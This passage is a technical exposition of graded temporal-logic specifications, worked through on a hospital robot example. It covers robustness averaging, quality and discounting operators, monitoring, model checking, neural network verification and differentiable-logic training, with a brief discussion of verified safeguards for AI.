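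Averaging the margins distinguishes the two runs, but the average can be positive even when a robot breaks the rule. Run A gets 0.975 and the robot that stayed at 0.9 metres gets 0.4. If Run A's third distance had been 0.3 metres, the margins would be 1.5, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.9, and their average would still be 0.825. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015), which adds averaged operators to STL, keeps positive and negative values separate because they could cancel out in a single average.

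Its averaged "eventually" also gives a higher value when the goal is reached sooner. It averages the values for every possible earlier deadline in the window. Suppose the robot has ten minutes to reach the ward, and once it arrives it is half a metre inside the target area. If it arrives at minute 7, the positive value is 0 for deadlines before minute 7 and 0.5 for later ones, so the average is 0.15. If it arrives at minute 5, the average is 0.25.

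Another way to keep the sign correct is to count compliant states as 0 when averaging a run that contains a violation, and to average the actual margins when every state complies. The single dip to 0.3 metres then scores −0.05, and following a patient at 0.3 metres scores −0.2. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) also use averages instead of extremes. But an engineer can no longer tell from an average how much error could occur without changing the verdict. Run A's average margin is 0.975 metres, yet an error of just over 0.4 metres in the third reading could hide a violation.

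*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes temporary lapses from lasting ones without any measurements. It gives "always p" one of five truth values. From best to worst, these are for traces on which p never fails, fails only finitely often, both holds and fails infinitely often, holds only finitely often, and never holds. The aim is for small lapses in the surroundings to cause only small lapses in the system. For example, if office workers wrongly visit a robot's dock a few times and then stop, the robot should eventually be able to return to its dock from anywhere. The scheme suits a robot that runs indefinitely, but it can't distinguish one crowded patient from twenty, because both numbers are finite.

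### Metres against minutes

STL's minimum also compares quantities in different units. Suppose the specification requires a distance of at least 0.5 metres and delivery within 10 minutes, and delivery time is measured as well as distance. Run A has margins of 0.4 metres and 3 minutes, so the minimum is 0.4 and distance is the weak point. If distance is in centimetres instead, the margins are 40 and 3, and time becomes the weak point of the same run.

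The usual solution is to divide each margin by a reference amount. Using the widths of the sloping lines for "comfortable" and "promptly", which are 1 metre and 10 minutes, would make Run A's margins 0.4 and 0.3. Dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign, so the pass-or-fail verdict stays the same. The choice of reference amounts can change the ranking of runs, though, so whoever picks them has to decide how many minutes should count as much as a metre.

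Weighted versions of STL let the specifier give some requirements or moments more importance. One rule multiplies a violation by the requirement's weight w and a positive margin by 1 − w. With weights of 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for time, Run A's scaled margins become 0.08 and 0.24, so distance now determines the result. A scaled violation of 0.1 counts as 0.08 for distance and 0.02 for time. The signs stay correct too, as long as the weights lie strictly between 0 and 1.

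Writing the deadline as a time window causes a different problem. The value of "eventually, within 10 minutes, the robot is within 1 metre of the station" depends only on how close the robot gets in that time, so arriving at minute 2 scores no better than arriving at 9 minutes 59. Fainekos and Pappas deliberately left margins in time aside. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) introduced a separate measure, time robustness, which is how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses it for control. Run A arrived at minute 7 and could have arrived up to 3 minutes later. The specifier still has to combine the two numbers, one in metres and one in minutes.

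### Degrees and quality operators

The second approach starts with degrees from 0 to 1. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) describes LTL[F], which extends Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) with a set F of functions on those degrees. The standard functions are the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not". "Always" is again the lowest degree along the trace and "eventually" the highest. The specifier can add any other function to F. A useful one is the weighted average, x ⊕ y = λx + (1 − λ)y, where λ is the weight of x.

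In the basic version of LTL[F], the simplest statements are either true or false, and the degrees come only from the functions. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* extends the logic to basic statements that are themselves partly true, and the hospital robot needs this for "comfortable" and "prompt". Its instruction could then be

(always comfortable) ⊕ (eventually (delivered and prompt))

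where "prompt" has the degree that a delivery at that moment would get.

| Minute | Distance | Comfortable | Delivered | Prompt | Delivered and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 m | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.4 m | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For Run A, the lowest degree in the "comfortable" column is 0.4 and the highest in the last column is 0.8. The instruction has degree 0.6 with equal weights and 0.5 with three-quarters of the weight on comfort. For Run B, the corresponding degrees are 0.55 and 0.575. Run B has a higher degree than Run A when comfort has more than 60 per cent of the weight.

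The position of the average in the formula also matters. Suppose the robot squealed at the start, so its quietness at the four moments was 0.4, 1, 1 and 1. "Always (comfortable ⊕ quiet)", with equal weights, averages the two values at each moment and then takes the worst result, which is 0.7. "(Always comfortable) ⊕ (always quiet)" averages the worst value of each, although they occurred at different moments, and gives 0.4. An engineer formalising "it should always be quiet and comfortable to be around" could reasonably write either formula.

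Another quality operator multiplies a degree by a constant. Almagor and colleagues use it to lower the degree of specifications that a system satisfies only because nothing happened. For example, "Whenever a patient calls, the robot comes" has degree 1 on a night without calls. They would add "and not ¾(always no call)". On a silent night, "always no call" has degree 1, so the added part has degree 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the whole specification can't exceed that. If anyone calls, the added part has degree 1 and doesn't lower the result. This suits a test run, where a silent night is poor evidence that the robot works. It would be unfair as a score for the robot's performance, since the robot can't make patients call.

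In LTL[F], the degree of "always" still depends on the worst moment, so one bad moment gives it a low degree. The functions in F combine the degrees of subformulas, so they can't by themselves average over a trace of arbitrary length.

### The sooner the better

*Discounting in LTL* adds operators that reduce the effect of later events. A discounting function η gives each step i a factor between 0 and 1, and the factors strictly decrease towards 0 from one step to the next. The discounted "eventually" multiplies the degree at each step by that step's factor and takes the highest result. With a factor of 0.9 per minute, a delivery after t minutes gets a degree of 0.9 to the power t.

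| Delivery time | Degree of "promptly" (sloping line) | Discounted "eventually delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 0.59 |
| 7 minutes | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 20 minutes | 0 | 0.12 |

The columns reflect different preferences about delay. On the sloping line, all delays up to 5 minutes are equally good and all delays over 15 are equally bad. With discounting, the score falls with every minute of delay, and it falls most in the first minute. A ward that gains nothing from getting medicine in under 5 minutes should prefer the sloping line.

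"Always" can also be discounted. If a rule first breaks at step i, the result is 1 − η(i), so a late violation lowers the degree only slightly (Nakagawa and Hasuo, 2014, *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*). With the same factor of 0.9, crowding a patient in minute 7 leaves a degree of 0.52, and crowding one in minute 30 leaves 0.96. That might suit a machine that has to run without a fault for as long as possible, but it doesn't suit the distance rule, because patients deserve as much room in minute 30 as in minute 7. The logic also includes the ordinary operators, so the specifier can discount the delivery and use an ordinary "always" for the distance rule.

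Nakagawa and Hasuo average the two discounted operators to express a trade-off, such as reaching one event soon while putting off another. They also note that a best run may not exist. For example, if the specification is "eventually recharge, and put off recharging as long as possible", with a discount factor of one half per step, recharging at step i gives a degree of 1 − (1/2)ⁱ. Waiting one more step is therefore always better, but never recharging gives 0.

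Waiting is also risky when the opportunity may not return. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) describes an electric car that can replace its battery only at stations, which appear at random during a run of k steps. Replacing the battery at step t scores t/k, because an early replacement wastes charge, and missing every station scores 0. A controller designed for the worst case takes the first station it meets, which guarantees only 1/k. If the controller instead waits until halfway and then takes the next station, its expected score approaches 1/2 for long runs, with a small risk of 0. The better strategy under this formula therefore depends on whether the designer cares about the worst run or the average one.

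### Vague timing in requirements documents

Requirements engineers had been putting similar phrases into structured English. In 2009, Jon Whittle, Pete Sawyer and colleagues published RELAX, a requirements language for systems that adapt while they run. Its operators include "as early as possible", "as late as possible", "as many as possible" and "as close as possible to" a stated frequency. Engineers first separate the requirements that must always hold from those that the system may relax in bad conditions, and use the vague operators only for the second group. For each relaxed requirement, they also list what is uncertain in the environment, what the system can monitor, and how the two relate. For the hospital robot, these might be how crowded the corridor is, the camera images, and a way to estimate crowding from them.

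RELAX's semantics are defined in a fuzzy temporal logic. Almagor and colleagues describe such logics as giving an event or state at a given time a value from 0 to 1. RELAX also makes the timing fuzzy. "As early as possible" refers to a fuzzy duration, whose membership function is 1 for no delay and falls continuously as the delay grows. The language doesn't specify how steeply the function falls, so a ten-minute delay could have degree 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the function someone chooses.

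When the event and its timing are both matters of degree, the formula has to combine them. Suppose the robot's warning to the ward is clear to degree 0.5 at first and fully clear some minutes later, and the two moments count as "early" to degrees 0.9 and 0.48. A formula that takes the minimum of clarity and earliness at each moment, and then the higher of the two values, gives 0.5, from the first moment. Multiplying clarity by earliness instead of taking the minimum, as discounting does, gives 0.48, from the second moment.

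The curve also doesn't account for circumstances, although "as early as possible" ordinarily means as early as circumstances allow. A robot that takes 12 minutes because a corridor is blocked may have been as early as possible in that sense, but it gets 0.3 on the hospital's sloping line. To represent this reading, the engineer would have to compare the delay with the shortest one achievable that day.

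### Why the minimum?

Nearly all of these logics use the minimum for "and", and the papers seldom give much explanation for the choice. Fainekos and Pappas adopt it as "established in the framework of multi-valued logics". Nayak and colleagues call it natural and cite Hájek's account of t-norms, but the product and the Łukasiewicz "and" are also t-norms. Almagor and colleagues say it was common practice in earlier work. These reasons do not show that the minimum matches what people mean by "and", and the students in Aachen who rated metallic containers did not follow it.

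For robustness values, the disturbance theorem gives a better defence of using the minimum. If a run meets one distance rule by 0.4 metres and another by 0.6, a disturbance of 0.4 metres is enough to reach the limit of the first. The minimum therefore measures how large an error in the run can be before the verdict can change, and a product or an average would give the wrong value.

Taking the minimum of equal degrees also leaves the degree unchanged, which matters more over time than in a single list of requirements. If a robot's comfort stays at 0.9 through a log of 100 entries, the product falls to about 0.00003, while the minimum stays at 0.9. Fainekos and Pappas note that many Boolean rewritings remain valid, such as moving "not" inwards through a formula, so tools can rearrange a specification without changing its value. Nakagawa and Hasuo point out that minimum and maximum always return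 one of the degrees they are given, which helps algorithms that check these formulas.

An average is also safe to repeat if the entries are evenly spaced, so that property alone isn't a reason to choose the minimum over an average. The disturbance argument applies only to quantities that the same error can affect. It justifies the minimum in "always at least half a metre", but not in "prompt and comfortable", because no single disturbance can be measured in both minutes and metres. Almagor and colleagues' LTL[F] leaves open how to combine promptness and comfort, since F can contain any function. The specifier can keep the minimum for the half-metre limit and ask the staff how the other two should combine.

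## Checking that behaviour reaches a required degree

A manager who uses a graded specification to approve or reject a robot has to choose a required degree, say 0.7, and check whether the robot reaches it. To pass this threshold check on one trace, the formula must have a degree of at least 0.7 on that trace, which can be checked from a log. For a model of the robot and its surroundings, every run that the model allows must reach 0.7. For a neural network, the output must meet the requirement for every input in some region. The last two checks also cover behaviour that nobody has observed, so they require a proof.

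### One trace

A monitor is a program that computes a formula's value from a trace. The definition of "until" compares every possible arrival time with everything that came before it, but a monitor can avoid most of that work by starting at the end of the log. If v(t) is the value of "p until q" from time t on, then

v(t) = max(q(t), min(p(t), v(t + 1)))

because either q holds now, or p holds now and "p until q" holds from the next state on. At the last state, v equals q.

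The earlier rule requires the robot to keep a distance from people until it reaches the nurses' station. In run A, the margins at the four states were 1.5, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9 for distance from people, and −11, −6, −2 and 0.5 for arrival. The monitor works backwards from the last state, where it gets 0.5. It then gets max(−2, min(0.4, 0.5)) = 0.4 for the third state, and 0.4 again for the second and first. It visits each state only once, so a log twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

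During the run, v(t + 1) is not yet available, but the monitor can substitute its lowest and highest possible values and compute the range of results still possible.

| Readings so far | Lowest possible final value | Highest possible final value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After the third reading the robot could still fail by never reaching the station, but it could no longer finish above 0.4. If the manager had demanded a margin of 0.5 metres, the monitor could have reported a failure before the robot arrived. A monitor can reject a run early on "always", because its value can only fall as readings come in, and approve a run early on "eventually", because its value can only rise. An average can also be bounded before the run ends. Run A's comfort dropped to 0.4 at minute 5, so from then on an equal average of "always comfortable"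 and "eventually delivered and prompt" could not exceed 0.7.

Some formulas can be neither confirmed nor refuted from a finite log. For example, "Whenever a patient calls, the robot eventually comes" has no deadline, so however long the log is, the robot might still answer every call or ignore the next one. If the formula includes a deadline, a finite log can be enough to detect a violation.

### Every run of a model

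Model checking usually starts from a model with finitely many states and arrows showing which state can follow which. Almagor and colleagues give the model the degree of its worst run, so the model reaches 0.7 only if every run does. There may be infinitely many runs, each infinitely long, so a program can't examine them one by one.

The procedure relies on an LTL[F] formula having only finitely many possible values. A basic statement that is true or false has two possible values. A function such as an average has at most one value for each combination of its parts' values. The temporal operators add no new values, because they take minimums and maximums. A formula with n symbols therefore has at most 2ⁿ values. Graded basic statements don't change the argument much, because a finite model contains only finitely many degrees.

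Suppose the only comfort degrees in the robot's model are 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1, and the only promptness degrees are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. An equal average of "always comfortable" and "eventually delivered and prompt" then has 16 combinations to consider. To reach 0.7, the two parts must add up to at least 1.4, which happens in exactly two ways:

- comfort never falls below 0.9, and the robot delivers with a promptness of at least 0.5
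- comfort never falls below 0.4, and the robot delivers with a promptness of 1

Both are ordinary Boolean requirements. Almagor and colleagues prove that every LTL[F] formula with a threshold has a Boolean translation like this, although it can be exponentially longer. So once the manager fixes a threshold, a Boolean formula can express the same requirement as the graded one. The graded formula's advantages are that it is shorter and can be reused for every threshold.

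Almagor and colleagues avoid writing out the long translation by building an automaton directly from the graded formula. The automaton is a simple machine that reads a run state by state, and each of its own states holds a guess at the current value of every part of the formula. Successive guesses must be consistent. For example, the value of "always comfortable" now must be the smaller of the comfort now and the value of "always comfortable" at the next state. A further condition prevents the automaton from guessing forever that a delivery is still to come.

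To check the threshold, the automaton starts from guesses that put the whole formula below 0.7. The program combines the automaton with the model and searches for a run that fits both, which would be a counterexample. If such a run exists, there is also one with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever, so a finite search is enough. If the search finds none, the formula's value is at least 0.7 on every run.

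If visitors in the model may block the corridor for any length of time, the search finds a run in which they stay and the robot waits forever. The robot never delivers, so the average can't exceed 0.5. Real visitors leave eventually, so the engineer would add an assumption about how long they can stay, and the resulting proof would depend on that assumption.

In theory, the graded check costs about as much as the Boolean one.

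| Task | Boolean formulas | Graded formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Check every run of a model | PSPACE-complete | Same class, if the functions in F are easy enough to compute |
| The same with exponential discounting | No counterpart | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with discounting and averages | No counterpart | Undecidable |
| Build a controller automatically | 2EXPTIME-complete | Same class for the worst run, 2EXPTIME-complete for the expected degree |
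| Check the strategies of several agents | Non-elementary | Non-elementary |

A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the input, though the time may grow exponentially. For a 2EXPTIME problem, the time can grow as an exponential of an exponential, and for a non-elementary problem, no fixed number of nested exponentials is enough to bound it. Two problems in the same class can take very different amounts of time in practice, and a formula with thousands of possible values may produce a much larger automaton than a Boolean formula of the same length.

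The last row comes from *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours*, which extends LTL[F] to agents that choose strategies. A formula could measure the degree of promptness the robot can guarantee whatever the lift controller does. It could also measure how much either of them would gain by changing its strategy alone, which is 0 in a Nash equilibrium. The check always ends with an answer, but each further level of nested strategies adds another exponential to the running time.

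### Discounting and averages

A discounted formula can have infinitely many values, one for each possible delay, so counting values no longer works. The required degree makes the problem finite again. With a factor of 0.9 per minute, a delivery in minute 11 has a degree of 0.31 and one in minute 12 has 0.28. If the required degree is 0.3, the automaton only needs to count to 11. Nakagawa and Hasuo call this limit the event horizon. With a factor of 0.99, the limit would be 119. The number of states in *Discounting in LTL* likewise depends on how fast the discount shrinks.

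Almagor and colleagues prove that adding an operator for averaging two formulas to a logic with discounting makes the check undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Averaging lets a formula compare delays. If one event comes after i minutes and another after j, the average of 0.9ⁱ and 1 − 0.9ʲ is at least 0.5 exactly when i is at most j. A formula that can compare delays of any length can simulate a program that stores numbers of unlimited size, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will stop.

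This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. Nakagawa and Hasuo give an algorithm that finds a run within a chosen margin of the best possible degree, even when the formula uses averages. Applied to the negation of the formula, it finds a run within that margin of the worst degree. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the required degree is 0.7. If the run has degree 0.8, no run can be below 0.75, so the model passes. If it has degree 0.65, it is a counterexample. If its degree is between 0.7 and 0.75, the result is inconclusive, and the engineer can try a smaller margin. Repeatedly reducing the margin can fail to give an answer only if the worst degree is exactly 0.7, which should hardly matter to a manager who chose 0.7 by judgement.

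Averages over time are harder to check. Almagor and colleagues report that when other researchers added them to LTL, every variant of the check became undecidable. An engineer who wants to check a robot's average comfort exactly can limit the runs to a fixed length or use a less expressive logic. CTL, a temporal logic about the branching choices at each state, can still be checked in polynomial time with both discounting and averages of formulas added.

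### Every input to a neural network

Programs such as Marabou check a neural network over a region of inputs, because the inputs are real numbers and a finite list of states can't cover them. Flinkow and colleagues use Marabou on image classifiers, where the region contains every image in which each pixel value is within ε of its value in a test image. The requirement might be that the correct class gets the highest score. Marabou proves that no image in the region violates the requirement, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

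In the most common type of network, each unit either passes on its weighted input or outputs 0. If we fix which units output 0, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the region breaks a linear requirement. The verifier splits the problem into these cases and tries to rule out many at once, because a network with 1,000 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

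A proof is much stronger evidence than a failed search for violations. In one experiment by Flinkow and colleagues, a program searched for violations near each test image and found none for 99.8 per cent of them. On a sample of the images, the verifier Marabou proved the requirement for only 31.0 per cent and timed out after 30 seconds on 36.6 per cent, so it must have found violations for about a third.

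Marabou looks for an input that satisfies a list of constraints, one of which is that the requirement fails. An engineer therefore has to define failure by a threshold, such as a degree below 0.7 or a loss above 0, which turns the graded question into a yes-or-no one. The engineer can recover a degree by repeating the check with different thresholds. If each check halves the remaining range and none times out, seven checks locate the highest guaranteed degree to within 0.01.

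### Bounds for soft connectives

The minimum and maximum of linear functions are piecewise linear, so they suit this kind of verifier. The soft connectives of Quantitative Linear Logic suit it less well because they contain exponentials and logarithms. The hard loss uses the maximum for "and" and the minimum for "or", and Flinkow and colleagues prove that a Boolean formula is true exactly when this loss is at most 0. An engineer who has a bound only on the soft loss therefore needs to know what that bound implies about the hard loss.

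Let a₁ to aₙ be the losses of n requirements, let M be the largest of them, and let S be their soft "and":

S = (1/p) log(e^(pa₁) + … + e^(paₙ))

One term of the sum is e^(pM) and no term is larger, so the sum lies between e^(pM) and n·e^(pM). Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

M ≤ S ≤ M + (log n)/p

A proof that S is at most 0 therefore proves that all n requirements hold. The maximum gap between S and the largest loss grows with the number of requirements. With ten requirements and p = 5, the gap can be as large as 0.46, so a system that meets every requirement with a loss of −0.4 gets a soft loss of 0.06.

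For the soft "or", let m be the smallest loss and T the result. The same steps with the signs reversed give

m − (log n)/p ≤ T ≤ m

To prove that at least one alternative holds, the engineer must therefore show that T is at most −(log n)/p, which is −0.46 for ten alternatives with p = 5.

A soft "and" is also unsafe in the condition of an "if". The loss of "if a then b" is the loss of b minus the loss of a, so when a soft "and" overstates the loss of a, it understates the loss of the whole rule. The rule "if a person is near and the corridor is busy, the robot is slow" therefore needs an extra margin of (log 2)/p, even though it contains no "or".

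These inequalities compare the soft and hard losses at the same input. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved a bound linking the loss in testing to satisfaction of the hard specification. The inequalities can't supply one for a whole region, because a test measures the loss at only some of the region's inputs.

### Estimates from sampled runs

A real ward is too complicated for an exact model, so an engineer may prefer to run the robot many times and measure the robustness value of each run. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a guarantee about the next run without assuming any particular distribution of values. It assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely.

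After 99 test runs, a new run is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. If the lowest value in the tests was 0.12 metres, the probability that the new run's value is lower is at most 1 per cent. More generally, after n test runs, the probability that the next value is below the kth lowest is at most k/(n + 1).

That 1 per cent is an average over all the sets of test runs that the engineer might have collected, including lucky ones. A robot that breaks the rule on 3 per cent of its runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 99 independent tests. A manager who wants 95 per cent confidence about this particular robot can therefore conclude only that it breaks the rule on at most about 3 per cent of its runs.

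The method also works during a run. Suppose a program predicts the final robustness value halfway through, and the engineer records how much the prediction overestimated that value on each of 99 past runs. If the fifth-largest overestimate was 0.25 metres and the program now predicts 0.6 metres, the final value will be at least 0.35 metres with at least 95 per cent probability.

Exchangeability often fails in practice. Tests run on quiet mornings are poor evidence of how a robot will behave during visiting hours, and a robot that keeps learning after the tests may no longer behave as it did in them. Even when exchangeability holds, 99 tests will probably miss an event that happens once in 10,000 runs.

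If the probabilities are known, an engineer can calculate with them directly instead of sampling. Almagor and Kupferman distinguish the worst degree of any run, the highest degree reached with probability 1, and the expected degree. In one of their examples, a scheduler should answer each request with a grant that lasts two steps. But if requests eventually stop for good, it must never have granted anything for two steps in a row. The scheduler can't guarantee a degree above 2/3, because its grants can't depend on whether requests will stop later. If a request arrives at each step with some positive probability, the chance that requests stop forever is 0, so the scheduler can achieve an expected degree of 1.

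Almagor and Kupferman can also combine the measures, for example by maximising the expected degree among systems that reach a threshold with probability 1. The hospital staff could use this to require a minimum level of comfort and get the best average promptness possible at that level.

### What a certificate rests on

A certificate is evidence, which other people can check, that a system meets its specification. Verification engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be correct for the certificate to mean what it appears to mean. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second thesis of the British research programme of that name, Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs on a scale that human teams can't match. A small program can check each proof, so people don't need to trust the agents. They still have to trust the specification and the assumptions around it, which is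 why Ammann wants tools that help people write and audit them.

The plan is more modest than the one in the first thesis, from 2024, which was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely and has moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. There is some evidence that proofs can hold up in the real world. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But it is much easier to specify precisely how an operating system should handle memory than to define a comfortable distance.

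For the hospital robot, the trusted base includes the model of the ward and the sensors. If the ward model assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, the proof doesn't cover a running child. Comfort rises by 0.1 for every 10 centimetres, so if the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres, a proved comfort of 0.6 may be only 0.3. When a language model judges the predicate, the error has no comparable limit, and the engineer can rely only on the language model's measured agreement with people.

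Grading also adds numbers to the trusted base. The Boolean instruction had two, 10 minutes and 1 metre, while the graded one has four corner points, a weight and a required degree. The proof can't show that any of these is right, but the staff can at least check them together by looking at a few runs near the threshold and saying which they would accept.

One view is that, to keep the trusted base small, the top-level specification should leave out complicated human reactions. Each extra concern complicates both the program and the proof, and it can interact with the others. Ten concerns already make 45 pairs. Engineers can sometimes remove a specification from the trusted base by proving something about a larger system. For example, if they prove that a robot as a whole never hits anyone, the specification of its distance estimator becomes a step in that proof. A mistake in that specification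 then either makes the proof fail or doesn't affect the final guarantee.

This works for collisions because they are physical events. Comfort is harder, since the patients' reactions are part of what the staff want. Engineers could choose a simpler goal, such as fast recovery, and let the system model the patients' feelings only as far as this helps. But someone would still have to show that the simpler goal covers what patients care about, since patients may recover quickly even if robots constantly brushing past make them uncomfortable.

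Jilk (2016) raises a more general objection in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proving that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it always behaves acceptably. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The result also applies to graded specifications, because a threshold divides behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, as a Boolean rule does.

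The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents, as Jilk acknowledges, and it doesn't apply to models with finitely many states. He also describes a filter that inspects each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that breaks the rules. Engineers could verify the filter once and then change the agent freely, as long as its sensors and motors stayed the same. For the filter to work, the rules must always permit at least one action, which the half-metre rule doesn't do in a dense crowd.

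Jilk also objects that a proof about actions isn't a proof about their physical consequences. Ammann partly accepts this, since the thesis describes guarantees relative to a formal model and adds monitors that check whether observations still fit it. If a child runs faster than the model allows, the monitor could hand control to a simpler backup program that stops the robot. This protects only against errors that the sensors reveal in time. If the curve for "comfortable" is wrong, every observation can fit the model while the patients are unhappy, and the staff would have to ask them to find out.

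## Training a system on a graded specification

Engineers can use a graded specification to train a system as well as to check it. They turn the formula into a loss, train a neural network to reduce that loss, and then use a verifier to check whether the trained network satisfies the original formula. Researchers call a translation from formulas to such losses a differentiable logic. Affeldt and colleagues warn that translating a requirement into a loss by hand leads to major discrepancies between the two. They describe Vehicle, a tool that compiles one specification into both the loss and the verifier's input.

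### From a formula to a loss

Suppose a network sorts pictures of clothes by giving each class a score. The requirement is that on a picture of a boot, "boot" gets the highest score even if every pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. On the original picture, the scores are 2 for "boot", 1.5 for "sneaker" and −1 for "sandal". In Quantitative Linear Logic, the loss of each comparison is the rival's score minus the score for "boot", so the losses are −0.5 and −3. The soft "and" with hardness p = 1 combines them into −0.42, and because this is below 0, the requirement holds for this picture.

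A nearby picture might still violate it, so the training program searches for one. It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel's value, adjusts the values in the direction that raises the loss, and limits each pixel's total change to ε. In the clothing experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, the program took 20 such steps and ran each search twice. Suppose it finds a version of the boot on which "sneaker" scores 2.3 and the other scores are unchanged. The losses are now 0.3 and −3, which combine into 0.34.

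The program adds this loss to the ordinary prediction loss, which measures how well the network's answers match the labels. Training minimises the average, over all the training pictures, of

prediction loss + λ × (highest logical loss found within ε of the picture)

The program then computes the gradient, which is how much each of the network's weights affects this total, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the total. It repeats the search and the adjustment thousands of times. Flinkow and colleagues choose λ so that the gradient of the logical part is half as large as that of the prediction part. This stops a logic from gaining influence just because its losses are larger numbers.

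After training, the verifier Marabou tries to prove the same requirement for every possible picture within ε of a test picture, whereas training used only the violations that the search found.

### Why the gradient must not vanish

DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), from 2019, was one of the first differentiable logics made for machine learning. It translates the comparison a ≤ b into the loss max(a − b, 0), adds losses for "and", and multiplies them for "or". On the original boot picture, every comparison holds by some margin, so the DL2 loss is 0 and stays at 0 when the pixels change slightly. The loss therefore doesn't indicate how to change the pixels to find a violation, even if one is close by.

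The fuzzy versions of "if" have the same weakness, because they equal 1 whenever the second part is at least as true as the first. In Quantitative Linear Logic, the loss keeps changing below 0, so the search can use its gradient to identify "sneaker" as the closest rival. With p = 1, the comparison with "sneaker" gets 92 per cent of the gradient's weight and the one with "sandal" gets 8 per cent. With p = 5, the comparison with "sneaker" gets almost all of it.

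### How often the verifier found a proof

Flinkow and colleagues compared Quantitative Linear Logic with DL2, the "and" operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas, and four fuzzy logics: minimum, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. Yager's is an adjustable family that runs from the Łukasiewicz logic to the minimum. The baseline was a network trained on the labels alone.

The networks sorted handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), pictures of clothes and shoes (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs of dice. There were five requirements:

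- the correct class keeps the highest score
- the correct class keeps a score above a fixed number
- a piece of clothing scores higher for its own class than for any class of footwear, and the reverse for footwear
- the network never reports two opposite faces of a die at once
- the network reports exactly one face of each opposite pair

The table gives the percentage of test pictures for which Marabou proved the requirement, with the standard deviation over five training runs. Where the researchers tried several settings of a logic, the table gives the result for the best one. A dash means they report no result.

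| Requirement | Labels only | DL2 | Varnai and Dimarogonas | Best fuzzy logic | Quantitative Linear Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, digits | 0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0 | 0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Highest score, clothes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.2 ± 9.6 |
| Clothing and footwear | 19.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 28.4 ± 16.9 | – | 97.4 ± 2.7 |
| Score above a number, digits | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | – | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
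| Score above a number, clothes | 0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | – | 99.0 ± 1.0 |
| Never two opposite faces | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 82.4 ± 18.9 | 12.9 ± 13.2 | 82.9 ± 7.2 |
| Exactly one of each pair | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 5.9 ± 6.2 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

Quantitative Linear Logic is never behind, but the paper's claim that it does substantially better on every requirement is too strong. It ties with the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas when a score must stay above a number, and on opposite faces the difference between the two is far smaller than the spread. They tie because the first requirement is a single comparison with no "and" to interpret, so both logics produce the same loss. Both beat DL2 by a wide margin on that requirement, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a loss that continues below 0.

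The clothing and footwear result is the most convincing. Marabou timed out on 36.6 per cent of the pictures for DL2, but even if all of those had passed, DL2 would have reached only 67.6 per cent. The 97.4 per cent figure is for the softest setting, p = 1. With p = 5, the setting used in the main experiments, the rate was 87.2 ± 12.3 per cent, still far higher than DL2's.

The softest setting, p = 1, did best, although it approximates the minimum and maximum worst of the four tried. This fits a little awkwardly with Flinkow and colleagues' suspicion that the logic works well because its connectives approximate these functions. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the connectives from that of the range of the loss.

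The results on the digits depend heavily on the random start of training. DL2's five rates have a mean of 10.4, so they add up to 52. Their standard deviation is 21.6, which requires at least one rate of about 46 and leaves almost nothing for the other four. So one DL2 network did about as well as the average network trained with Quantitative Linear Logic. A team that trained only one network with each logic could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

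The proofs also came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 97.6 to 96.1 per cent for the digits, and from 87.4 to 84.4 per cent for the clothing and footwear networks at p = 1.

These networks are tiny by current standards. They take 28-by-28-pixel images and begin with two layers of 4 and 8 filters. Verification still took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative, and the same percentages can't be expected from a robot's vision system.

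### Attacks that miss violations

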